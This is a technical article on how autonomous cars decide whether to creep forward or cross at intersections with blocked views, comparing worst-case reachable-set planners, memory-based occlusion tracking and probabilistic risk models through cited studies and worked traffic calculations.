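Between 180 and 1,800 vehicles an hour, the threshold hardly depends on the traffic. More vehicles make the blind crossing more dangerous, but they also lengthen the wait after creeping, and the two effects roughly cancel. The decision depends on how the designers value a collision. With q at 0.01, creeping is worth its delay in every row if K is one million (K × q is 10,000 seconds) and in none if K is 200 (2 seconds). Traffic makes a real difference only on a nearly empty street, where even K = 200 with q = 1 would have the car cross without creeping.

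Delays of this size also occur in simulation. The 2024 paper *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* simulates a car turning left across two lanes while a stopped vehicle blocks part of its view. A planner that allowed for hidden vehicles approached cautiously and arrived 3.8 seconds later than a planner given every road user's position. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles had to brake hard when one appeared, and stopped 6.4 metres further on than the other two.

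*Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a method that limits a car's speed according to the risk of hidden road users. Compared with making no allowance for them, the method took 1.48 times as long to cross an intersection and cut the average collision rate by a factor of up to 6.14, or 84%. If a crossing took ten seconds without the method, the added delay would be 4.8 seconds. Assuming the full 84% reduction, that delay would be worth it at any K (the seconds of delay worth accepting to avoid one collision) above 5,700 if the car would otherwise crash once in 1,000 crossings, or above 57 if it would crash once in ten.

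### Judging the creep one step at a time

A planner can apply the same rule to each small movement. At a corner, this can make it stop too early because most of the extra view may come at the end of the creep, as it does at the narrow crossing with 5-metre roads.

At 360 vehicles an hour and without a safety margin, creeping one metre past the edge lowers the chance of a hidden conflict from 21% to 16%, and the next 70 centimetres lower it to zero. Suppose K × q is 10 seconds and the car creeps at one metre per second. The first metre takes one second but is worth only half a second of delay, so a planner that looks one metre ahead keeps the car where it is. The whole creep takes 1.7 seconds and is worth 2.1, so a planner that looks all the way to the clear view moves the car forward.

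A planner with a short horizon and a modest collision penalty K could stay at the edge of a junction indefinitely. A large K removes this problem, because even a small gain from creeping is then worth a second of delay.

### What creeping costs other people

The rule so far counts only the ego car's time and the collisions that creeping prevents. Once K is large, the few seconds of delay hardly matter compared with any collisions that creeping causes.

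At the stop sign, the ego car ends up with its nose 0.85 metres into the near lane, level with the side of a passing car. It waits there for a gap while an average of e^(λT) − 1 vehicles go by. With T at 5.5 seconds, that is 0.7 vehicles at a flow of 360 an hour, two at 720 and nearly 15 at 1,800. If half of them are in the near lane, about 0.4, one and seven pass close to the nose.

At 360 cars an hour, an average of 0.4 drivers pass the nose, and creeping removes a 39% chance of a hidden conflict. These figures are almost equal, so creeping reduces collisions only if a driver is less likely to hit a stationary nose at the edge of the lane than a car driving right across it. That is very probably true, since a small swerve avoids the nose. At 1,800 cars an hour, seven drivers pass the nose and creeping removes a 92% chance of a hidden conflict, so each driver has to be about eight times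 less likely to hit the nose than a crossing car. Some drivers will brake or move towards the oncoming lane, which is a drawback even if nobody collides.

Creeping also delays the vehicles queuing behind the ego car. If five are waiting, each second of creeping delays six vehicles by a second, so the thresholds in the last table rise sixfold. If side-street drivers arrive at random, Troutbeck and Brilon's equation gives an average delay of roughly Adams' delay divided by 1 − x, where x is the share of the side street's capacity in use. The average delay is therefore about twice Adams' delay at half capacity and five times Adams' delay at 80%.

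Creeping reduces the number of vehicles that can leave a side street during a gap in traffic. In one example, 17 queuing vehicles leave during a single 40-second gap, one every 2.33 seconds. If each had to creep for four seconds first, only about ten would get out. At a busy blind corner, a driverless car that creeps slowly delays the people queuing behind it until well after it has left.

### When arrivals are not random

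Real traffic differs from a Poisson process in ways that can make these numbers too high or too low. For example, vehicles in one lane can't be arbitrarily close together, but at 1,440 vehicles an hour, random arrivals would include 56 gaps an hour shorter than a tenth of a second. Troutbeck and Brilon consider these short gaps harmless in themselves, because no driver would accept one.

Adams' formula leaves out the spacing between vehicles, which matters more for long gaps. In a busy lane, vehicles that keep about two seconds apart take up most of the time and leave less for a long gap. Cowan's revised formula accounts for this spacing and for the tendency of vehicles to travel in bunches. For someone who needs four seconds to cross a single stream of 1,200 vehicles an hour, Adams' formula gives a mean wait of 4.4 seconds. Cowan's gives about 24 seconds if the vehicles travel in bunches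 of three on average, and more than two and a half minutes if every vehicle travels alone. At 360 vehicles an hour, the two formulas differ by only about a second and a half.

Bunching therefore shortens the wait, because vehicles that follow each other closely leave longer gaps between groups. It also makes the moment after a vehicle passes a bad time to cross blind. With bunches of three on average, two of every three vehicles have another about two seconds behind them. From the stop sign, that follower would still be hidden by the parked cars when the leader reached the intersection.

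Nearby traffic signals produce much larger groups of vehicles, called platoons. De Andrade (2021) explains in *The Effect of Signal Coordination on TWSC Intersections in HCS* (TWSC means two-way stop-controlled), a note for users of a traffic-analysis program, that with more platooning at the same flow, a larger share of the gaps available to side-street drivers are long. Several vehicles can use one long gap.

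Suppose a signal up the road has a 90-second cycle, and all the traffic comes from that direction at 360 vehicles an hour, or nine per cycle. If eight of them come within 20 seconds and one at a random moment in the other 70, the average rate is a poor guide to when to go. With one second of view, the chance of a hidden conflict is 86% during those 20 seconds and 7% during the other 70. The Poisson formula, using the average rate, gives 39% throughout.

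In this case, watching from the line does help. A car that sees the end of a platoon pass knows something about traffic in the next minute, and it could also learn the signal cycle or get it from a map. But this works best when traffic comes from one side. A method published by the National Academies divides an hour into periods with no platoon, a platoon from the left, a platoon from the right, and platoons from both. On a two-way street with signals at both ends, the periods with no platoon may be short.

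It is less clear how far from a signal this holds. A National Academies study of stop-controlled intersections included some within half a mile of a signal to capture the effect. Platoons spread out as they travel, so the effect should fade with distance. Yet *The Effect of Upstream Traffic Signal on Capacity* found that the 2010 Highway Capacity Manual's method showed little change with distance, and proposed two replacements for it.

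### Where creeping pays

The table below assumes random arrivals, a required gap of 6 seconds from the line and 5.5 seconds after creeping, and a K of around one million. The percentages are the chances of a hidden conflict for a car that crosses from the line, and the waits are averages.

| View from the line | Light traffic (180 an hour) | Medium (720 an hour) | Heavy (1,800 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
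| Good (6 s or more) | Don't creep. Wait about 1 s for a gap | Don't creep for the view. Wait about 6 s | Don't creep for the view. Wait about 32 s |
| Partial (3 s) | 14%. Creep, then wait about 1 s | 45%. Creep, then wait about 5 s | 78%. Creep only as far as the edge of the lane. Expect 24 s or more |
| Very poor (1 s) | 22%. Creep, then wait about 1 s | 63%. Creep, but check how far the nose goes into the lane | 92%. Creep only if the view opens before the lane. Otherwise choose another route |

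In the top row, the car already sees every vehicle that matters. Rolling forward would still shorten its crossing a little, but the car could do that without entering the lane.

Creeping is also a poor choice when the obstruction is about to leave. A bus at a stop may be gone in 20 seconds. With K at one million, waiting those 20 seconds is better than creeping if creeping would add more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of a collision. With a bus on the left of the stop sign, the ego car's nose would have to go almost 1.5 metres into the lane, well into the path of a passing car, so waiting is almost certainly better.

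At some corners, the car's nose reaches the traffic before the car has a clear view, and the extra delay is not the problem, whatever the value of K. This happens on the 5 metre roads if traffic keeps to the near half of the street. Creeping there replaces the risk of crossing blind with the risk that an unseen vehicle hits the nose. The second risk may still be smaller on a quiet street, since the nose is a smaller target and moves slowly, but applying the break-even rule requires an estimate of how often drivers hit the noses of creeping cars.

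Creeping forward for a better view gains little in very dense traffic. A single lane where vehicles keep two seconds apart carries at most 1,800 an hour, and at that flow there is never a six-second gap. A car that creeps out sees a solid stream of vehicles, which it could have guessed from the stop line, and its nose is now beside them. It may do better to turn right instead, which in the United States means joining the near lane and needing a gap only in the traffic from the left. If 1,800 vehicles an hour split evenly between the two directions, turning right cuts the mean wait for a six-second gap from 32 seconds to about 8.

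## Can a car be safe against every vehicle that might be hidden?

The break-even rule allows some chance of a collision in return for less delay. Under worst-case planning, whose simplest form is the phantom-vehicle rule, the ego car enters the conflict zone only if it would get clear of any vehicle that could be hidden, even one whose driver doesn't react.

At many corners, a car can be safe against every vehicle that might be hidden, as long as the assumptions hold. At the tightest corners, guarding against all of them keeps the car at the stop line forever, even if the street is empty.

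### From one phantom to a set of places

Assuming that a phantom moves at constant speed is a simplification, because a real hidden vehicle could be speeding up, braking or standing still. Engineers therefore calculate its reachable set, which contains every place it could be at a given time under stated limits on its speed and acceleration.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a planner that accounts for hidden vehicles. The planner finds each place where the edge of the car's view crosses a lane that leads into the car's path, ignoring lanes whose traffic has to give way. At each of these places, it assumes there is one hidden vehicle, which could be travelling at any speed from zero to 110% of the limit. One vehicle per lane is enough, because any vehicle further back would arrive later.

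The planner then calculates in two ways how far the phantom could get. One calculation allows any braking, turning or acceleration up to 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of tyre grip. The other keeps the phantom in its lane and below its top speed. A real vehicle would have to obey both limits, so the planner keeps only the places that appear in both results. Where this set is hard to compute exactly, the planner overestimates it, which can delay the car but doesn't make it less safe.

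At the American stop sign, the edge of the view is 15 metres away, and a hidden vehicle is assumed to travel at up to 110% of the speed limit, or 14.8 metres per second. After one second, the positions it could have reached stretch from the edge of the view almost to the driverless car's path. After two seconds, they extend about 15 metres past that path.

### A braking plan in reserve

Each plan has the car drive as intended for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. The planner checks both parts against the reachable sets. If neither part overlaps them, the car drives the first part and the planner starts again. If either does, the planner tries a lower acceleration. If no plan passes, the car follows the braking plan that passed a tenth of a second earlier. A car that starts out safe therefore always has a tested way to stop.

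The reserve plan's braking rate is a compromise. Gentler braking is more comfortable but takes longer. The reachable sets grow during that time, so more plans fail the check. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 metres per second squared, half their simulated car's maximum.

Orzechowski and colleagues note that the reserve plan can't end in a stop once the car is crossing or joining another lane. The plan has to get the car all the way through, so the car may pass its last stopping point only if it can clear the conflict zone before any hidden vehicle could arrive.

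In a simulated T-junction, a container hid one arm until the driverless car was about 2 metres from the lane it was joining. With a planner that ignored hidden vehicles, the car approached at 9 metres per second, detected the other car after 2.1 seconds and braked too late. With the worst-case planner, it had slowed to about 2.4 metres per second by the time the other car came into view, and it stopped for that car. If the road had been clear, it could have joined the lane without stopping, so planning for the worst case doesn't always require a full stop.

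### What the guarantee covers

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extended the method to hidden pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. Koschi and Althoff tested it on real roads with a BMW 7 Series, and their software ran fast enough to replan 50 times a second.

The guarantee, called legal safety, is that the driverless car doesn't cause a collision. Nobody can guarantee that it will never be in one, since another driver can always run into the back of it. The car assumes that hidden road users stay within limits set by traffic law, and designers can loosen or switch off a limit that they expect people to break.

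The guarantee doesn't depend on the hidden driver braking, or even looking. It does depend on the following.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Hidden vehicles stay below a speed cap | A driver does 45 mph on a 30 mph street |
| They keep to the rules on lanes and priority | Someone overtakes on the wrong side of the road |
| The sensors detect everything in view | The lidar misses a dark car in one scan |
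| The ego car moves as planned | It pulls away slowly on a wet road |

Suppose the ego car is at a more open corner, where it can see 58 metres each way from the line. It takes 3.9 seconds to cross, so it has just enough room to cross ahead of anyone doing up to 33 mph. A driver doing 45 mph covers the 58 metres in 2.9 seconds and arrives while the ego car is still in the lane. A higher assumed speed cap would account for that driver, but the car would need a longer view everywhere.

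### Treating the hidden driver as an opponent

Orzechowski's planner checks a plan against everything a hidden vehicle could do, given what the ego car sees now. But half a second later the ego car will see more, and it can react. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) includes this ability to see more and react in the safety guarantee by treating the problem as a pursuit game. The hidden driver tries to hit the ego car and always knows where it is. The ego car can't see the hidden vehicle until it comes into view, and from then on both sides see everything.

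The forward hidden set contains every position and speed that the pursuer could have reached by a given moment without being seen. The danger zone contains every position and speed from which the pursuer could force a collision even if the ego car saw it and responded as well as possible. If the two sets never overlap during the plan, the ego car is safe, because it will still have time to avoid any vehicle that appears.

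Zhang and Fisac also proved the converse, that if every possible plan leads to an overlap, some hidden vehicle could force a collision. In theory, then, no rule that keeps the guarantee can be less cautious than this one. In practice, their planner uses larger sets because the exact ones take too long to calculate.

This planner is less cautious than Orzechowski's because it can plan a different response to each vehicle that might appear. A car approaching a junction may be able to brake for a vehicle that appears close by and accelerate ahead of one that appears far away. Orzechowski's planner needs a single path that avoids both.

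The proof covers one hidden pursuer at a time, so the planner must still keep clear of the whole reachable set of any others. The tests also assumed perfect perception and did not count a car stopped inside the intersection as safe.

In the CARLA simulator, the ego car approached a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the traffic. A comparison planner that avoided every position a hidden vehicle could reach froze before the junction every time. The game-based planner slowed down on the approach. In one run, the other vehicle came into view late and far enough away for the ego car to accelerate through the junction ahead of it. In another, the ego car saw the vehicle earlier, stopped, let it pass and then pulled out slowly. These runs are demonstrations, and Zhang and Fisac don't report a collision rate.

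### Why the car gets stuck

The comparison planner froze because it didn't account for what the car would see later. It looked three seconds ahead with a speed limit of 15 metres per second, so its reachable set grew by the full 45 metres. A planner that accounts for later observations can avoid this kind of deadlock.

At the American stop sign, a better planner alone can't make the ego car safe against every hidden vehicle. The ego car's nose reaches the through lane after 3 metres of creeping, but it doesn't see far enough to the left until it has crept 3.85 metres. In those last 0.85 metres, it can't stop safely and can't yet be sure of getting across.

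A rolling start doesn't help much. Suppose the car approaches at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. To stop short of the lane, it must brake by the time its nose is half a metre away. From there it sees about 21 metres to the left. It needs 2.7 seconds to get clear, and a vehicle at 30 mph covers nearly 36 metres in that time.

Even if the designers assumed that nobody on the cross street ever exceeded 20 mph, the car would have to creep forward 3.4 metres, which would still put its nose in the lane.

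This calculation doesn't use the arrival rate λ, so the worst-case rule gives the same answer for ten vehicles an hour as for 1,800, and even on a closed road. The answer depends on where the car's view ends, how fast a hidden vehicle could be going and where the conflict zone begins. On the 15-metre roads, by contrast, the car sees far enough with its nose almost at the edge, so the rule never causes a deadlock there, however busy the road, and the car only has to wait for a gap that it can see.

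### Remembering which stretches were empty

In another of Orzechowski's simulations, a passing car blocked the ego car's view of a lane that it had partly seen a moment earlier. The planner ignored that earlier view and slowed down more than it needed to. A planner that remembers what the car has seen can avoid some of this slowing and keep the safety guarantee.

The planner starts by assuming that a vehicle could be anywhere the car can't see. At the next step, it works out everywhere those possible vehicles could have reached within the speed and acceleration limits. It then removes every place that the sensors now see to be empty, and repeats the process. The remaining places are where a hidden vehicle could still be.

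Suppose the ego car sees 80 metres of empty lane, and then a van pulls up and hides everything beyond 15 metres. A planner with no memory immediately moves the phantom up to 15 metres. If the planner remembers the earlier view, it can calculate that the nearest vehicle was at least 80 metres away and has since approached at no more than 13.4 metres a second. The ego car needs a gap of 52 metres to cross with no margin, so it can still start crossing up to about two seconds after the van arrives.

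The car's memory of a hidden stretch stays valid for longer if the blocker hides only the middle and the car can see both ends. Nothing can then enter the hidden part without passing through a visible one, unless it comes from a driveway. But memory helps little when the car is already stopped at a line of parked cars, because it has never seen the street beyond 15 metres and new vehicles can keep arriving there.

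*Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* (Wang, Burger and Stiller, 2021) narrows down the hidden vehicle's possible speeds as well as its position. For example, a vehicle that has spent five seconds behind a ten-metre truck can't have been doing 30 mph. *Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) instead tracks positions across the full width of the road. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) adds the same kind of tracking to a planner that uses phantom road users.

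The best test of how much memory helps with real sensors is a master's thesis from TU Delft, Theunisse (2024), *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*. Theunisse ran the *Foresee the Unseen* method on a small wheeled robot with a lidar, at a model crossroads with lanes half a metre wide. Two more robots and some simulated vehicles served as traffic. The robot's target speed was only 0.4 metres per second, but Theunisse kept the travel times to the intersection the same as in the original simulations, so times measured in the experiment are roughly comparable to those on a real road.

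Theunisse compared planners with and without memory, including versions of each that allowed for errors in the lidar, the robot's position, its steering and the computing delay. Each planner drove three times through each of six traffic situations. Memory shortened the crossing by 2.2 seconds. Most of the gain came when a departing vehicle blocked the robot's view of the next lane. The planner without memory had to wait until it could see the lane again, while the one with memory could already rule out a hidden vehicle.

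Without the error allowances, memory saved time in all six situations, but with them the saving was statistically significant in only three. Memory also cut the smallest gap that the robot would accept by about 30%, from 3.9 to 2.7 metres without the allowances and from 6.7 to 4.7 metres with them. The allowances therefore increased the gap by more than memory reduced it.

Theunisse then parked a vehicle beside the robot's lane to provoke a deadlock. The table gives the number of successful crossings out of seven.

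| Position of the parked vehicle | Memory, no error allowances | No memory, no error allowances | Either planner with error allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the intersection, with the no-stopping zone 15 cm larger | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| At the intersection | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 cm back | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 30 cm back | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 50 cm back | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A difference of fifteen centimetres on this model, or about a metre on a real street, determined whether the planner without memory crossed every time or never. Adding memory let the planner cross where it had been stuck, but not when it also allowed for sensor errors. When Theunisse removed only the allowances that affected the field of view, the planner with memory crossed every time again. So better sensors would probably help a car at a blind corner more than better steering would.

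Memory also adds a way for the guarantee to fail. Very rarely, the lidar missed another robot in one scan. A planner without memory would recover at the next scan, but the planner with memory had already removed that area from the hidden set and did not put it back when the robot reappeared. Theunisse suggests adding back anything the lidar detects on the road.

The error allowances also don't cover every error. Most were one or two standard deviations wide. If the errors follow the fitted distributions, about 16% exceed an allowance of one standard deviation and 2% exceed an allowance of two. Theunisse thinks the public should debate how wide the allowances should be.

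### Planning for what the car will see

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, July 2026) describes a planner that combines memory with a search through possible futures. The planner chooses only the car's speed along its lane, looking five seconds ahead in five stages and starting again every 0.2 seconds.

1. From the car's current state, the planner samples 128 ways of changing speed.
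2. It drops any that fail the "hope" condition. The hoped-for future is one in which visible vehicles do what the planner predicts and nothing comes out of hiding, and the car must not hit anything in it.
3. It drops any that fail the "prepare" condition. At the end of the stage, the car must have a fallback, in this case hard braking, that avoids every place where a seen or hidden vehicle could be.
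4. It sorts the survivors into 32 bands by speed, keeps the cheapest in each band and extends those through the next stage. Jerky driving and straying from the desired speed both add to the cost.
5. After the last stage, the car follows the cheapest complete plan. If no plan survives, it carries out the fallback from the previous round.

In later stages, the planner uses the view the car would have by then if nothing had appeared. Stretches of road that the car should have seen to be empty by then no longer count as hidden, so the planner can take into account that slowing down now will let the car go faster later.

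This optimism doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the first stage has to pass a stricter check. That stage and the braking after it must avoid a collision whatever a hidden vehicle could do from now on. The car commits only to driving that has passed this check, and it can revise the rest. The guarantee still requires the car to start in a safe state and the reachable sets to be at least as large as the real ones. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car perfectly perceives everything in view.

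The planner was tested in a one-dimensional simulation of a road crest, not at an intersection. The car drove at 14 metres per second towards the crest, which cut its view from 50 metres to 15. The road beyond was empty in one version and had a stationary vehicle on it in the other.

A planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed and couldn't stop in time. A second planner had a safety filter, a separate check that overrides a dangerous plan. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. When the road was empty, it sped up again until it triggered the filter again. The new planner slowed down early, never triggered the filter and stopped in time for the stationary vehicle.

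In the test, the car's fallback was to brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It could therefore stop within 15 metres only from a speed of about 11 metres per second or less, which is why it had to slow down.

At an intersection, the same planner would probably approach more smoothly, and at a fairly open corner it might roll through where a simpler planner would stop. But braking is no longer a safe fallback once the car's nose is in the conflict zone. At the American stop sign, no entry would pass the "prepare" condition, so the car would stay where it was.

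Zhang, Jiang and Chen (2023), in *Unveiling the Road Ahead*, handle blind intersections with model predictive control, in which the software repeatedly finds the best plan for the next few seconds, carries out the first step and plans again. Their planner assumes the worst case and removes risks from the calculation as the car moves forward and sees more. They argue that a worst-case rule takes less computing and that designers don't have to make a subjective choice about how much collision risk to tolerate. They report safe and efficient crossings in simulation.

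### Accepting a stated risk

In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) explicitly accept some risk. The designers set a tolerable risk ε, and the controller keeps the probability of safety, Ψ, at or above 1 − ε. The car is therefore not guaranteed to be safe against every vehicle that might be hidden.

To estimate Ψ, they simulate many ten-second drives from each combination of position and speed, with road users coming out of hiding at random. They store the results in a table that the car can look up as it drives. At each moment the car's acceleration must then satisfy

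dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2 × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

Ψ is allowed to fall when it is above the target, but more and more slowly as it gets close, and it has to rise when it is below. The car uses the acceleration closest to the planned one that satisfies this condition, and finding it takes very little computing.

The tests in the CARLA simulator used pedestrians stepping out from behind a parked truck, not cross traffic. Each method had 50 runs from each of several starting positions and speeds. The table shows averages over the five reported starting conditions.

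| Method | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' controller | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Brake whenever there is any estimated risk | 99% | 37.7 s |
| Always slow to a stop at the intersection, then go | 96% | 29.9 s |
| Reachable-set planner | 89% | 33.6 s |
| TransFuser, a driving model trained on an expert's driving | 63% | 22.6 s |
| Hold a set speed and brake on seeing a pedestrian | 80% | 17.7 s |

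Their controller was as safe as the most cautious method and took 43% less time. But that method simply braked by a fixed amount for a quarter of a second at any sign of risk, so it is a weak stand-in for the planners described above.

The reachable-set planner comes from *Occlusion-Aware MPC for Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation with Unseen Dynamic Obstacles* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022). It has a proof of safety, but it still collided in about one run in nine. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to an inaccurate model of how the simulated car moved. The planner had the right top speed for the pedestrians, but the proof failed because it also relied on that model of the car.

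The tolerances in these tests were 5% and 10%, far too high for a public road. Fifty runs are also too few to measure the risks that matter there. A method that crashes on average once in every 20 crossings still has about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a collision. The idea could work with a much smaller tolerance, but the simulations behind the table would then have to model very rare events accurately and use realistic figures for how often people appear.

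### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019), in *Risk Assessment and Planning with Bidirectional Reachability for Autonomous Driving*, object that judging risk by the worst case makes a car "overly conservative". They also point out that the safest action is often to stop, so the car may never reach its destination. Their planner samples possible collisions, works backwards to where the other vehicle would have to be now, and ignores any starting point that the sensors show is empty. It also includes a term that rewards moving forward. The planner doesn't guarantee safety, but on models of 73 real intersections it cut the median collision rate by a factor of 7.5 compared with earlier methods, and the car reached its goal at a higher speed.

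Orzechowski and colleagues reply that engineers should prove safety first and then work on comfort and traffic flow, even if the first driverless cars are slow as a result. Koschi and Althoff add that a guarantee based on traffic law is better than no guarantee, and most probabilistic methods provide none.

The other reply is that much of the caution came from crude planners, not from the guarantee. At Zhang and Fisac's T-junction, the comparison planner froze, but a planner with an equally strict guarantee got across. Memory saved Theunisse's robot a couple of seconds. At a corner where the view opens before the car reaches the lane, the remaining caution amounts to a few seconds of slow driving. That is a small delay when a collision counts as one million seconds, the value of K used for real streets.

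This reply doesn't cover the stop sign with parked cars, where the delay has no upper limit. The guarantee is worth having there only if a collision is infinitely bad, and nobody drives as if that were true. Zhang and Fisac's converse also means that no planner, however clever, can cross under the same assumptions. For the car to cross, its designers have to give up an assumption or add one. They can accept a small risk, count on hidden drivers to slow down, or let an override release the car after it has stopped. Otherwise the car has to take another route.

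## How do planners weigh the chance of a hidden vehicle?

Designers who accept a small risk need a planner that can estimate it. Some planners add up the risk from every hidden stretch of road and let the car go when the total falls below a limit. Others simulate what the car's sensors might detect and what the car might do over the next several seconds, then choose the action with the best average outcome. Because this second kind of planner simulates future views, it can choose to creep forward without a rule for creeping.

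### Adding up the risk along the road

The risk model of McGill and colleagues divides a lane into segments, each as long as the distance traffic covers in a tenth of a second. For each segment, the model stores the probability that it contains a vehicle and the probability of an incident if it does.

The model sets the occupancy probability at the far end of the lane to the chance that a vehicle arrives in one time step. Ten times a second, it moves all the probabilities along the lane at the speed of the traffic and spreads them out a little, because drivers' speeds differ. It also takes into account the sensors' reading of each segment they can see. McGill and colleagues assumed that the sensors detect a vehicle 85% of the time and wrongly report one in an empty segment 5% of the time. If the occupancy probability is initially 5%, one empty reading lowers it to 0.8% and a second lowers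 it to about 0.1%. A car with imperfect sensors therefore benefits from spending some time where the view is good.

The probability of an incident, which includes near misses as well as crashes, is 1 if the other vehicle is within its comfortable stopping distance, and 0 if it is too far away to arrive before the driverless car clears the intersection. In between, the probability falls exponentially with distance, because a driver further back has more time to notice the driverless car.

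The total risk, summed over every segment of every lane, is

r = Σ P(vehicle in segment) × P(incident if a vehicle is there)

The value r is the expected number of incidents if the car enters now. The chance of at least one incident can't be higher than r, so r is a cautious estimate of that chance as long as its inputs are right. The car enters when r is below 0.02.

The next table applies the sum to the American stop sign, with traffic split evenly between the two directions and a stopping distance of 26 metres. It uses McGill and colleagues' setting for driver attention, scaled up from model cars to full size, so the chance of an incident halves with every 14 metres beyond the stopping distance.

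| Vehicles per hour | r at the stop line | r with the nose at the edge of the lane | Creep needed for r to reach 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3.4 m |
| 360 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 3.6 m |
| 1,800 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 3.8 m |

The worst-case rule required a creep of 3.85 metres. Accepting some risk therefore shortens the creep by at most 45 centimetres here, and ten times the traffic lengthens it by only about 40 centimetres, because the view opens abruptly near the end. The driverless car could go from the line without creeping only if the street carried fewer than about 38 vehicles an hour.

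### Slowing down near the edge

While r is above the limit, the ego car follows what McGill and colleagues call a nudging policy. Inside a chosen distance from the intersection, its speed is

v′ = v × (distance left) / (distance at which nudging begins)

If the car's target speed is 5 metres per second and nudging begins 10 metres from the edge, the car is moving at 2.5 metres per second at the halfway point and 0.5 with one metre left. It takes 4.6 seconds to cover the first nine metres and another 4.6 to cover the next 90 centimetres, and in theory it never quite reaches the edge.

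The policy gives the sensors more time to look, but it keeps the car out of the conflict zone while r is too high. At the American stop sign, suppose the designers measure the distance to the edge of the through lane. In traffic of 360 vehicles an hour, the car stops at that edge with r at 0.08 and stays there. It would go only if the street carried fewer than about 90 vehicles an hour. So a risk limit doesn't necessarily remove the deadlock. The designers also have to let the car creep past the edge at a higher risk, or raise the limit.

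Once the car has started across, McGill and colleagues' controller can only hold or raise the car's speed, so that it doesn't linger in the intersection.

### Trials with model cars

McGill and colleagues tested the model on one-tenth-scale cars turning left into a two-lane road. Six other model cars drove round a loop at 0.75 metres per second, and the software hid parts of the road from the turning car. The turning car started 75 centimetres short of the junction at a random moment. They compared the model with a gap rule, under which the car turned as soon as it detected a large enough gap, with no allowance for hidden cars. A trial succeeded if the car completed the turn without touching another car. In the shared-control trials, a person set the speed by remote control and the software could override it.

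| | Trials | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model, full autonomy | 30 | 77% | 5.9 s |
| Gap rule, full autonomy | 20 | 75% | 3.8 s |
| Risk model, shared control | 20 | 85% | 9.7 s |
| Gap rule, shared control | 20 | 65% | 8.9 s |
| Risk model, all trials | 50 | 80% | 7.4 s |
| Gap rule, all trials | 40 | 70% | 6.4 s |

The risk model succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 70% for the other method, but took a second longer. A ten-point difference in 90 trials could easily be chance, and most of it comes from shared control. When the software drove alone, the two methods had almost the same success rate, and the risk model took two seconds longer.

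When the other cars slowed to 0.5 metres per second, the risk model's success rate fell from 90% to 70%. The gap rule collided in every trial with other cars nearby. When McGill and colleagues tripled the gap the rule required, from 20 to 60 centimetres, it succeeded in 80% of trials, more than the risk model. The original gap made the rule a weak baseline, since a car at 0.75 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in about a quarter of a second.

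The gap rule's 75% in the table equals the average of its 70% in faster traffic and its 80% with the larger gap, so the table appears to leave out the failures in between. Counting them would make the risk model look much better by comparison. A simple gap rule probably works about as well as the risk model once someone has tuned it to the traffic, but badly before that. The risk model coped with the change of speed without retuning, although its performance dropped.

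The ego car enters only when it expects fewer than 0.02 incidents, so it should have touched another car in fewer than one trial in 50. It did so in about one in five. The model assumes that most drivers with enough room will notice the ego car and react, which the looping cars may not have done.

### Clouds of imagined vehicles

*Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2018) represents hidden traffic as particles. Each particle is an imagined vehicle with a random position in a hidden stretch of lane and a random speed between 0 and 12 metres per second. The planner places about 33,000 particles in every 100 metres of hidden lane and predicts where each will be 1.5 seconds later. It then compares different accelerations for the driverless car, penalising each one for particles that would be close to the car at that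 point and for straying from the desired speed of 10 metres per second. For a tenth of a second, the car uses the acceleration with the lowest total penalty, and then the planner repeats the process.

The planner uses a single weight to balance the desired speed against the particles, and sets no limit on the risk. Yu and colleagues chose a value for the weight that they found to be a good compromise.

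A simulation tested the planner on the layouts of 73 real intersections around Ann Arbor, Michigan, with buildings placed 2 metres from the road. The driverless car approached at 10 metres per second to turn left among five other vehicles, which kept the same speeds regardless of what it did. Over 2,000 random scenes at each intersection, the median collision rate across intersections was 1.45%, compared with 5.40% for the same planner without the particles that represent possible hidden vehicles. The 95th-percentile rate was 2.61%, compared with 12.64%. The car also braked less abruptly, because it slowed down on every approach, even with no other vehicle in sight.

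A collision rate of 1.45% is still about one collision in 70 turns. A later method by Yu and colleagues, which works backwards from possible collisions, had a median rate of 0.20%, compared with 1.70% for an earlier method, and had no collisions at nine of the real layouts.

The particle calculation doesn't include traffic volume, so the cloud is equally dense on a deserted street and a busy one. The resulting cost measures how easily a hidden vehicle could be in the way, but it is a poor measure of how likely one is to exist. The planner can use a better distribution if someone supplies it, such as one based on the arrival rate λ.

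### A formula instead of a cloud

Simulating tens of thousands of particles takes time, so *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Park, Choi and colleagues, replaces them with a formula. For each point on the driverless car's route, the formula measures how many combinations of hidden starting position and speed would bring a vehicle there in time. It multiplies the result by the length of the hidden stretch, because a longer stretch is more likely to contain a vehicle. The calculation took 1.3 to 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 19 to 40 for a particle method.

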